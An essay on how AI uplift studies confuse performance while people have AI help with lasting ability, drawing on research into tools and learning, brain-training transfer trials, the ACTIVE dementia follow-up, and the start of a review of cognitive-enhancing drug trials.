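# Measuring whether AI assistance makes people more able or only lends them ability

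## What does an uplift study measure, and what can it miss?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance at a task, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. This change is called *uplift*. Economists run such experiments to see how AI affects productivity, education researchers to see whether it helps students, and AI developers and governments to judge how much a chatbot could help someone with harmful plans. Most of these studies compare the *assisted performance* of one group (how well people do while the AI is available) with the *unassisted performance* of another group that has no AI. The difference measures how much more people can do while they have the AI. The usual design does not show whether those people have become more able or would drop back to their old level, or below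 it, once the AI is gone.

*70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork* (O'Neill, 2026) describes one 15-year-old from Pennsylvania who told The Wall Street Journal that he had come to rely on an AI search tool on his school laptop for answers to his daily algebra work. He got mostly B's during the year but failed the final, and he said "it was hard to think" in a test without the AI.

Something similar happened to a whole class at Brown University. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the economist Roberto Serrano gave his 86 students a closed-book midterm to take at home in March 2026. He had made it harder than usual, but the average was 96, compared with somewhere between 65 and 80 in earlier years. When the graders ran the questions through ChatGPT, it produced a needlessly convoluted proof that also appeared in dozens of the students' answers. Serrano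 held the final in person, and the average was 48.

We can't tell from the fall from 96 to 48 how much ability, if any, the students lost to AI. The final was a different exam from the midterm. Between the two, 27 students dropped the course, 22 of them with perfect midterm scores, and nobody established which students had used AI. Even without these problems, we wouldn't know how the same students would have done on the final if they had worked through the course without AI. They might have averaged 70, or 48 again. The algebra student's story lacks the same comparison.

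### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to get either the AI or, in the *control group*, the alternative. On average, the two groups then have the same talent, motivation and prior knowledge, so a difference in scores larger than chance could plausibly produce comes from access to the AI.

Measured uplift depends on what the control group has as well as what the AI group has. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Interviewees described control groups that had basic internet search, other software, or human experts to consult. One of them, discussing trials of the coding assistant Copilot, noted that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot arrived. Uplift over a plain text editor is different from uplift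 over autocomplete, and a figure given without its comparison doesn't show which one a study measured.

To compare trials that use different tests, researchers convert each result into an *effect size*, written d or g. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are within the groups. For example, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes an experiment in which generative AI raised undergraduates' later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 4 points, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of students who had no AI.

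A *confidence interval* shows how precise such an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means the data are consistent with no effect. Small trials give wide intervals. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people in two equal groups, an observed effect of 0.4 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.78, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

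### Effects with a tool and effects of it

The question of what people keep after a tool is gone is much older than chatbots. The psychologist Gavriel Salomon raised it about computers in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (1990), and Salomon, Perkins and Globerson gave it the form still cited today in *Partners in Cognition* (1991). They distinguished effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people achieve while they work with it, from effects *of* a technology, the "cognitive residue" that people still have when they work without it.

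Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1992), in *Coparticipando en el conocimiento*, the Spanish translation of their paper, use the abacus as an example. An expert operator calculates better with an abacus, which is an effect with the tool. The operator may also calculate better without one after internalizing its procedures, which is an effect of the tool. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, later used the example of a metronome. A pianist can play more rhythmically while it ticks, or can keep a better sense of rhythm afterward.

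Neither effect guarantees the other. A pencil transforms what a person can remember and calculate on paper without necessarily improving memory or mental arithmetic. Salomon and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in older technologies but found little, because writing and television spread alongside many other social changes that make their effects hard to isolate. The Vai of Liberia offered a rare chance to separate literacy from schooling, since they teach their own script outside schools. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole compared Vai who could read and write with Vai who could not. According to Salomon and colleagues, they found no cognitive consequences of literacy among ordinary learners, but did find some among people who taught the script. Early computer studies were also mixed, with some finding lasting effects and others finding none. Salomon and colleagues thought this was mostly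 because of how the students had worked, and that those who deliberately drew general procedures from what they did with the computer gained a lasting benefit. They did not expect people to do this unprompted in ordinary use.

They also saw that the distinction raises the question of what ability means. We can treat ability as belonging to the joint system of person and tool, and judge the finished product regardless of who or what made it. Or we can still treat it as belonging to the person, and ask what the person contributed. Researchers usually measure uplift in the first way.

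### Performance during practice and learning

Psychologists who study practice drew a related distinction between learning and performance in work that did not involve AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as "relatively permanent changes in behavior or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer". Transfer means applying a skill to other tasks, whether closely related to the one practised (*near* transfer) or only loosely related (*far* transfer). Performance is what a teacher or experimenter can observe during practice or right after it, and it can rise or fall for reasons that may be temporary.

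Learning can occur without any visible change in performance. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and until then it made as many errors as rats that never found food. Once the food appeared, the group's errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food every day, because it had already been learning the maze on the days without food.

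The opposite case, where good scores in practice hide poor learning, is the worrying one for anyone interested in AI. In 1979 John Shea and Robyn Morgan taught people three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. Everyone practised each movement 18 times, either finishing one movement before starting the next or doing all three in a random mixture. Those who practised one movement at a time were faster throughout practice, but those who practised in a mixture were faster overall on tests 10 minutes and 10 days later. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor found the same reversal in mathematics in 2007. Students who practised calculating the volumes of four differently shaped objects one shape at a time solved more of the practice problems than students who practised the shapes in mixed order, but did worse a week later.

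Blocked practice resembles an AI assistant in that both can do part of a student's work. A student who has just solved three problems about the same shape already knows which method the fourth one needs, and so doesn't have to choose it. The analogy is limited because an assistant can also explain the method, which a schedule cannot. But it shows that a support can raise every score a teacher sees while students learn less, and that nobody can detect this from the practice scores.

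The timing of a test also matters, because a test straight after practice still measures performance by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition. So there is reason to separate a *withdrawal test*, which people who practised with AI take without it, from a *retention test*, which is a withdrawal test after a delay of days, weeks or longer. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) applies the distinction to education, using the example of cramming. A student who crams can do well the next morning but remember little later. The paper also cites a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work with AI help, but the improvement shrank when the researchers removed the AI.

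### One number, two ingredients

A little notation makes it easier to see what an uplift figure contains. Let Y(p,t) be the average score of a group, where p describes practice and t describes the test. Each is 0 without AI and 1 with it. So Y(1,0) is the average score of people who practised with AI and took the test without it. There are four combinations, and the scores below are invented:

| | Test without AI (t = 0) | Test with AI (t = 1) |
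|---|---|---|
| **Practice without AI (p = 0)** | Y(0,0) = 60 | Y(0,1) = 78 |
| **Practice with AI (p = 1)** | Y(1,0) = 54 | Y(1,1) = 82 |

Many uplift studies report Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). One group has the AI throughout, the other never has it, and the researchers subtract. In the invented example the uplift is 82 − 60 = 22 points. Now add Y(1,0) to that difference and take it away again, which changes nothing, and regroup:

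Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The first bracket is the *lasting gain*, the difference in later unassisted performance between people who practised with AI and people who practised without it, which can be negative. The second is the *assistance gap*, the difference between scores with the AI and scores without it after the same practice. It measures *borrowed competence*, performance that is present with the AI and absent without it. The equation holds for any scores, provided they come from tests of equal difficulty and comparable people.

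With the invented numbers, the lasting gain is 54 − 60 = −6 and the assistance gap is 82 − 54 = 28. A study that reported only "an uplift of 22 points" would be correct, but its readers wouldn't learn that participants ended up 6 points worse on their own.

They couldn't work it out from the published scores either. A trial with two groups observes Y(0,0) and Y(1,1), and Y(1,0) can be anything at all:

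| Y(0,0) | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0), not measured | Lasting gain | Assistance gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82 | 54 | −6 | 28 | 22 |
| 60 | 82 | 60 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 60 | 82 | 70 | +10 | 12 | 22 |
| 60 | 82 | 82 | +22 | 0 | 22 |

In the last row, people keep the whole gain after the AI is taken away, as they would if they had been taught. In the second row, they keep none of it but are no worse off than before, as with a stepladder. Someone deciding whether to give the AI to trainee nurses would want to know which row applies. Only a test without the AI would show that, and a larger sample or a more careful analysis of the same two groups would not help.

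Experiments have found both gains and losses in unaided performance after people used AI. The rise of 0.27 standard deviations in *When AI performs, what remains?* was in unaided scores, and it persisted a week later. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites a field experiment in which unrestricted access to generative AI improved students' mathematics while they had it but reduced their unaided performance shortly afterwards. So when a study doesn't report unaided scores, a reader can't safely assume what they would have been.

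The Brown exams have the opposite omission. If we generously assume that every student used AI up to and including the midterm and that the two exams were equally hard, then 96 stands in for Y(1,1), 48 stands in for Y(1,0), and the 48-point fall is an assistance gap. The fall doesn't measure lost ability, because any lost ability would be the difference between 48 and Y(0,0), which nobody observed.

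People who practise with an AI also learn how to use it, including what to ask and when to distrust the answer. *Skill at using the tool* is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the advantage that people with AI practice have over people without it when both groups take the test with the AI. In the example it is 82 − 78 = 4 points. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who works at an AI company, said that a complete novice may show little uplift but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about the tools. A short trial in which people first use the AI during the test estimates something close to Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), which is 18 points here and includes neither the tool skill nor the lasting loss.

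The AI adds 18 points to the scores of people who practised without it and 28 to the scores of people who practised with it. Only 4 of the extra 10 points come from tool skill. The other 6 are the lasting loss, which widens the assistance gap by lowering people's scores without the AI. People can come to benefit more from a tool partly because they have got worse at working without it, so an employer who noticed the larger benefit might wrongly conclude that staff had become much better at working with the AI.

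The uplift is also easier to detect than the lasting loss. If the standard deviation on the invented test is 20 points, the uplift is an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, and the loss is an effect of −0.3. With 110 participants in two equal groups, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, well above zero. The interval for the loss runs from about −0.68 to 0.08, which includes zero. A trial of ordinary size could therefore add a withdrawal test and still be unable to tell a real loss from none.

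### Competing meanings of "uplift"

The word "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, compares how organizations used it in documents from 2024 and 2025. RAND applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic used it mainly when discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one version of a model over another. No people take the test in that comparison, so it is not a difference between any of the four scores above. In marketing, "uplift modelling" is a statistical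 technique for predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment, so that a company can target them.

Economists mostly ask RAND's question in terms of productivity effects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists gains in professional writing, software development, consulting, customer support, legal work and taxi driving. According to the paper, much of that research measures performance while the AI is available. A few studies then tested people without it, with mixed results.

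Safety researchers and economists often estimate the same kind of difference, but they study different tasks and care about different people. They also interpret the results differently, so a "large uplift" can be good news in an economics paper and a warning in a safety paper.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes improvement, when access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or lower it. The word also blurs the distinctions between the questions that different communities ask. Its preferred term is "treatment effect," since an effect can go in either direction. Paskov and colleagues agree that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some trials, including one of software developers by Joel Becker and colleagues, find no increase. They keep the term because policy circles have settled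 on it.

The objection that "uplift" assumes a benefit is fair, but a neutral term like "treatment effect" leaves the most important ambiguity here unresolved. A treatment effect on test scores can be an effect on assisted or unassisted scores, and in the invented example it is +22 for assisted scores and −6 for unassisted ones. The proposed standards suggest replacing "uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. This is a clear improvement, but a researcher could name all four without saying whether people could use the AI during the test.

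## What did brain-training trials find about skills that carry over?

A test without the AI shows whether people have kept something from their practice, but not how broadly they can use it. A student who practised algebra with an assistant might have become better only at similar problems, or at mathematics in general. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far the benefits of practice spread. Much of the best evidence comes from trials of *brain training*, which consists of mental exercises, usually on a computer, meant to improve memory, attention or intelligence.

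### Near and far transfer

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, use school subjects to illustrate the difference between near and far transfer. Getting better at geometry by studying algebra is near transfer, while getting better at Chinese that way would be far transfer. Brain-training researchers mostly hope for far transfer, since few people want to be good at a memory game for its own sake.

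Around 1900 many educators took far transfer for granted, believing that Latin and other hard subjects strengthened attention and learning in general, as exercise strengthens a muscle. According to the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), Edward Thorndike and his colleagues tested this belief and found that people seemed to learn more specific things. Thorndike proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that both use the same facts and skills.

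Understanding also affects how well people can apply a skill in new conditions. In an experiment that Charles Judd described in 1908, two groups of children threw darts at a target 12 inches under water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes an underwater target appear to be somewhere it isn't. The groups did equally well at that depth, but when the target was 4 inches deep, the children who knew about refraction did much better.

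Practice can also make people worse at a related task. Abraham and Edith Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring out an amount of water with three jars. Some people first solved five puzzles that encouraged the same long method. On later puzzles with a much shorter solution, 74% of the adults who had this practice still used the long method, compared with none of the adults who hadn't.

Transfer can fall anywhere between "near" and "far". Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the long argument about far transfer on researchers comparing "apples and oranges", and they proposed nine dimensions for describing the distance between training and test. Three concern what people carry over: how specific or general the skill is, what change in performance researchers look for, and how much people have to remember for themselves to use the skill. The other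 six describe the context. The table gives invented examples for a student who has learned algebra from written exercises in class.

| Dimension of context | A test close to the training | A test far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Geometry | Chinese |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | A shop |
| Time | Later the same day | Three years later |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | Planning a household budget |
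| Social setting | Working alone, as before | Working in a team |
| Format | Written problems | Problems read aloud |

Time counts as distance here, so a retention test requires more transfer than the same test given right after practice. A test can also be far from the training on one dimension and close on all the others. If a student solves the same kind of equation in the same classroom three years later, the transfer is far only in time. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but they thought researchers had not tested critical conditions for many of the main questions. They also thought it was a mistake to estimate one average effect for far transfer.

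### From a memory game to an intelligence test

*Working memory* is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it, as when adding up the prices on a bill. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. People who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the other, so some researchers hoped that training working memory would raise fluid intelligence.

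The best-known exercise of this kind is the *n-back task*. A person follows a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n places earlier. If n is 2 and the series is K, P, K, R, P, the second K is a match, but the second P is not because it comes three places after the first. In the *dual* version, people follow two series at once, the positions of a square on a screen and spoken letters, with a new pair every three seconds. The program raises n when a person does well and lowers it when they do badly, so the task stays hard.

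Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that people who practised the n-back task became better at intelligence tests. According to Yong (2008), in *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence*, the researchers recruited 70 students and trained half of them for about half an hour a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. All the students took a test of fluid intelligence before and after. The untrained students improved slightly, as people often do on a second attempt, but the trained students improved more, and those who had trained the longest improved the most. This was surprising because the intelligence tests looked nothing like the n-back task, and many psychologists believed that fluid intelligence hardly changes in adults.

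In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), Redick, Shipstead and colleagues pointed out several weaknesses in this result. Jaeggi and colleagues had pooled four small studies, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. Students in the 8-day study took a different intelligence test from the rest, and those in the 19-day study had 20 minutes for a test that the 12-day and 17-day students had to do in 10. The 8-day and 12-day studies showed no significant gain by themselves. Longer training may have worked better, but the differences in test and time limit could also explain the apparent dose effect.

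Redick and colleagues also objected that Jaeggi and colleagues had mostly used a *passive* control group, whose members were given nothing to do between the two tests. Students who have trained every day for weeks may try harder on the second test, or do better because they expect to. An *active* control group spends the same amount of time on a different activity that is as demanding and believable as the training. If the trained group still improves more, effort and expectation are less likely to be the reason.

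In their own trial, 24 people practised the dual n-back task, 29 practised a visual search task and 20 had no training. Both tasks got harder as people improved. In the search task, people had to find a letter F among similar letters and report which way it faced. Earlier studies with more than 500 people had found no relation between working memory and performance on such searches, so practising them was unlikely to improve working memory. The two trained groups completed 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and everyone took 17 tests of different abilities before, halfway through and after the training period.

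The n-back group got better at the n-back task, and 22 of its 24 members reached a higher level in the last session than in the first. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved on any of the 17 tests. The n-back group didn't even improve on two other kinds of working-memory test, where many researchers would have counted a gain as near transfer. Its members were still more likely than the other participants to believe that their memory had improved.

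The trial also had flaws. Three of the tests were so easy that people scored close to the maximum at the start. Redick and colleagues didn't assign everyone at random, since they first tried to match the groups on three of the tests. They calculated that they had better than a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They put the effect in the 2008 paper at 0.68 standard deviations, but they could easily have missed a true effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

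Other researchers got similar results with active control groups. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or an object-tracking exercise. Both groups got better at the task they practised and were still better six months later, but neither improved more than an untrained group on anything else. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared five weeks of n-back training with processing-speed training in 57 people aged 30 to 60, and also found no benefit for working memory or fluid intelligence.

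Small trials can miss small effects, but in 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on 11,430 people who had trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning. Another practised a broader mix of memory, attention and mathematics, similar to commercial brain-training games. The control group looked up the answers to obscure questions. Both trained groups improved at their exercises but showed no general improvement over the control group on four tests of reasoning and memory. The group that had practised memory could remember 0.03 more digits than before training, while the control group could remember 0.2 more. The training was lighter than in the n-back trials, at a suggested minimum of ten minutes three times a week. That may have been too little, but Redick and colleagues gave people much more training and didn't find transfer either.

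In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) tested 60,222 people in two internet studies. Those who said they used brain-training programs did no better than the others on tests of working memory, reasoning and verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because participants chose whether to train, and people who worry about their memory may be more likely to do so.

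### Putting the trials together

A *meta-analysis* combines trials by averaging their effect sizes, with more weight for the larger trials. Researchers also have to interpret differences between the trials' results, which can arise by chance. Gobet and Sala use an example from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who generated results by computer for 30 imaginary studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, and the studies averaged 40 people each. Chance alone made the correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, with 19 of them statistically significant. It also produced apparent patterns, for instance that more of the studies in large organizations found a significant link.

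Before explaining why trials disagree, researchers need to estimate how much the results would differ by chance alone, given the size of the trials. Any variation beyond that is *true variance*, and it may have a cause worth finding, such as one kind of training working better than another.

Gobet, Sala and their colleagues applied this method to meta-analyses themselves, which is called a *second-order meta-analysis*. They took 14 meta-analyses that shared no data and treated the average from each as a single result. Together, the 14 included 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. They covered working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exergames, which are video games that involve physical exercise.

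There were ten averages for far transfer, each for one kind of training in one population, such as working-memory training in older adults. They ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, with an overall mean of 0.12. Chance alone should have produced a variance of 0.00235 between the averages, but the actual variance was only 0.00129, so there was no sign that any kind of training worked better than the others.

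An effect of 0.12 would equal only about two points on an IQ test, and even that figure is probably too high. It includes trials with passive control groups and isn't corrected for *publication bias*, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. When Gobet and Sala and their colleagues kept only the trials with active controls and corrected for publication bias, the ten averages ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, with a mean of 0.00. But near transfer remained after they ruled out placebo effects, though its size seemed to depend on the participants' age.

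An earlier meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found much the same contrast for working-memory training. As Redick and colleagues summarize it, training raised people's scores on other tests of verbal working memory by 0.79 standard deviations and of spatial working memory by 0.52, but on tests of nonverbal ability by only 0.19. The gain in nonverbal ability was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with an untreated control group and 0.00 in the 10 comparisons with a treated one.

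Gobet and Sala conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist". Their evidence is strong for working-memory training in adults, where 27 samples had active controls, but much thinner elsewhere. There were only three such samples for chess and four for video games in older adults. In the uncorrected figures, the true effects also differed by about 0.2 standard deviations from one trial to another, both for music lessons and for working-memory training in older adults. Gobet and Sala think the type of control group explains most of any true variation.

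### The dispute over averages and control groups

In 2019 Shawn Green and 47 other cognitive-training researchers published recommendations for the field. They objected to "brain training" as a category, because each programme is different and so should have its own pattern of effects. They also argued that studies had used such different methods that they were hard or impossible to compare, in meta-analyses or otherwise. They wanted better trials and more funding for them.

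Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test whether programmes differ in their effects by measuring the true variance. If working-memory training worked and chess didn't, for example, their average effects should differ by more than chance predicts, and they don't. Gobet and Sala also don't see how training could help some people and do nothing for the rest, because the overall average would then be above zero.

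This seems to me a good answer to the claim that brain training as a whole has promise, but a weaker answer to Barnett and Ceci's concern about comparing unlike things.

An average covers only the kinds of training and test that researchers have tried, and most have tried a few weeks of exercises followed by a standard test. A quite different programme may still produce far transfer, but anyone who claims that it does now has to show it in a trial with a good control group.

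Jacky Au and colleagues raised a separate objection after comparing active with passive control groups across many trials and finding no meaningful difference in how the two performed. If they are right, researchers have less reason to discard trials with passive controls, and the higher averages deserve more weight. But Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) report in *Can we enhance working memory?* that some meta-analyses have found larger training effects against passive controls than against active ones, while others have found no difference.

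Gobet and Sala give several reasons to distrust the comparison by Au and colleagues. It counted some trials more than once because it combined overlapping meta-analyses, and it left out meta-analyses published after 2016. It also mixed near transfer with far transfer. Gobet and Sala find little or no placebo effect in near transfer, so combining them could hide a difference that exists only for far transfer.

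The two sides may also mean different things by an "active" control group. One laboratory in Padua repeatedly found medium to large benefits from a working-memory programme for older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives, which few people would expect to sharpen their minds. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer. A meta-analysis that counts the questionnaires as an active control will tend to find little difference between active and passive control groups.

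The case against far transfer depends only partly on which control groups one prefers. Gobet and Sala estimate that publication bias inflates effects by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. If that holds for far transfer, correcting for it alone would lower the average effect from 0.12 to between 0.02 and 0.07.

### The ACTIVE trial

The most hopeful evidence for brain training comes from a trial that began before most of this research. Between March 1998 and October 1999, the Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly study (ACTIVE) recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in six American metropolitan areas. A computer assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups had up to ten sessions of training, each lasting 60 to 75 minutes, over five or six weeks:

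- Speed training took place on a computer. People searched for visual information that became more complex and appeared for shorter and shorter times.
- Memory training taught strategies for remembering verbal material.
- Reasoning training taught people to solve problems that follow a pattern.

The fourth group, a passive control group, had no training and no contact. Some of the trained people also had up to four *booster* sessions at 11 months and again at 35 months after the start.

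ACTIVE's first results were mainly about near transfer. Right after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at the ability they had trained. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in those abilities ten years later, which is unusually long for a training effect. After ten years, trained people also reported less difficulty with everyday activities than the control group did, but they were judging themselves and knew they had been trained. Gobet and Sala (2022) didn't think ACTIVE had produced compelling evidence of far transfer.

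Another ten-year analysis found less dementia in the speed group than in the control group. But the researchers had identified dementia partly from test scores, so training that raised those scores could have lowered the number of cases without protecting anyone from the disease. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The claims recorded doctors' diagnoses of dementia between 1999 and 2019, even for participants who had dropped out of the trial. The analysis covered 2,021 people, since many of the others had a type of Medicare plan with incomplete records.

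Coe and colleagues report *hazard ratios*, which compare how quickly people in two groups receive a diagnosis. A ratio of 0.75 means that at any given time, people in the first group who are alive and undiagnosed receive diagnoses at a 25% lower rate than those in the second. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | People diagnosed | Hazard ratio against the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
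| Control | 239 of 491 | |
| Memory training | 231 of 516 | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 223 of 502 | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training | 223 of 512 | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 105 of 264 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 92 of 201 | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

Only the people who had speed training with boosters had a significantly lower rate of dementia diagnosis than the control group. Memory and reasoning training had no significant effect, with or without boosters. If the speed-training result is real, at most 18 sessions, or about 22 hours of practice, delayed dementia diagnoses over two decades, an outcome far from the training in both time and content.

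One reason for caution is that the control group had no contact with the trainers, so the trained groups could differ from it because of company, attention or their own expectations. Expectations seem less likely to affect an insurance record 15 years later than a test score the same month, but they might change how people live or when they see a doctor. The memory and reasoning groups provide a rough check, because they had similar sessions with different exercises. Across everyone assigned to each kind of training, the three hazard ratios were almost the same, at 0.85, 0.87 and 0.88. Speed training shows an advantage only when Coe and colleagues divide the groups by booster training.

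To be eligible for boosters, people had to complete at least eight of the ten original sessions, and people who do that may already be healthier or more organized than those who don't. Among trained people, 43% of those eligible were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 52% of those who weren't. The control group includes both sorts of people, so comparing it with the booster group isn't quite fair.

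Selection can't easily explain the whole result, though, because the people who had speed training without boosters had also completed at least eight sessions, and they did no better than the control group. The fairest comparison is between eligible people in the speed group who were randomly assigned to boosters and those who weren't. Its hazard ratio was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. This also favors boosters, but much less decisively than the contrast between 0.75 and 1.01 suggests.

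Coe and colleagues made 12 comparisons, not counting a further analysis by age. They compared three kinds of training with the control group, then did the same for six subgroups with and without boosters, and then compared boosted with unboosted people within each kind of training. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. They aren't independent, so 46% is too high. But the interval for the main result implies a p-value of about 0.02, and a standard correction for 12 comparisons would require one below 0.004.

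The study's preregistration, the plan researchers file in advance, didn't mention the booster analysis. Coe and colleagues say they left it out by mistake and that boosters were part of the trial's design from the beginning. They are right about the design, but that doesn't show which analyses they would have emphasized if the results had been different. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

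They suggest that speed training may have worked because it got harder as people improved, while the memory and reasoning courses mainly taught strategies. But the n-back and visual search tasks in the trial by Redick and colleagues also got harder as people improved, and the training didn't improve performance on other tests. That trial studied young adults and measured a different outcome, so both findings can be true. A new trial would need to compare speed training with booster sessions to an equally long active control before anyone could be confident that it delays dementia.

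### Why one test isn't enough

In most brain-training trials, participants improved their scores on the exercises themselves, but it is hard to tell what such an improvement means. An experiment by Anders Ericsson and colleagues shows how misleading a single test can be. For more than a year, a college student practised repeating strings of digits from memory, a common test of short-term memory. He could remember about seven digits at the start and 70 or more by the end.

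He did it by using what he knew about running, according to the National Research Council. He broke the string of digits into groups and remembered them as race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he was back to about seven. He had learned an effective method for digits, but his memory for other things was the same as before.

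The same confusion can affect a meta-analysis. Rodas and colleagues describe work by Anna Soveri and others, who found that several earlier reviews had overestimated the benefits of working-memory training by counting improvements on slightly different versions of the training task as improvements in working memory. Someone who has practised the n-back task with letters will probably do better at it with shapes, but that could be because they have learned how to do n-back tasks.

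Any test score depends partly on the ability the test is meant to measure and partly on things peculiar to the test, such as its format or a trick for solving it. So Redick and colleagues used several tests for most abilities, with words, numbers and shapes. If fluid intelligence had increased, people should have improved on most of the fluid-intelligence tests, and improved less on tests of perceptual speed, which is less closely related to general intelligence. A gain on only one pattern-completion test would suggest that they had just got better at completing patterns.

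More tests also mean more chances of a false positive. With 17 tests and the usual 5% threshold, a training programme that does nothing will still produce, on average, nearly one significant result. Redick and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 1% and combined the tests of each ability into a single score. Gobet and Sala recommend a related method that estimates the ability from what its tests have in common. Green and colleagues worried that a long series of tests would tire people, and Gobet and Sala suggest measuring one or two abilities well rather than many badly.

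A withdrawal test needs the same variety. If students have practised one kind of equation with an AI, testing them on that kind can show whether they still know the procedure. To find out whether they have become better at algebra, researchers would also have to give them other kinds of equation, word problems, and problems where they must choose the method themselves.

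## Do drugs taken to improve thinking raise ability?

People who do brain training hope to keep the benefit after the exercises end, but people who take a drug to think better usually want something more temporary, such as a productive day or a good exam result. In trials of these drugs, as in trials of AI assistance, researchers therefore mostly measure how well people do while they have the help.

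Healthy people mainly take three prescription stimulants to improve their thinking. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and dextroamphetamine for one or both conditions, depending on the country. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) cites surveys suggesting that 10 to 20% of students use some drug to do better in exams.

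### Effects while the drug is active

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of methylphenidate, modafinil and d-amphetamine in people who weren't short of sleep. When a study tested people several times after a dose, they used the test closest to the drug's peak in the blood, about two hours after methylphenidate and three to three and a half hours after the other two. When people took a drug for several days, they used the results from the first day. Their effect sizes correspond to Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) in the notation used earlier, the benefit of having help during a test without having practised with it. To measure a lasting gain, researchers would have to test people after the drug had cleared.

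An asterisk marks statistically significant effects. *Updating* means replacing old items in working memory with new ones, and *inhibitory control* means holding back an automatic response.

| Mental function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
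| Inhibitory control | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | Only one study |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

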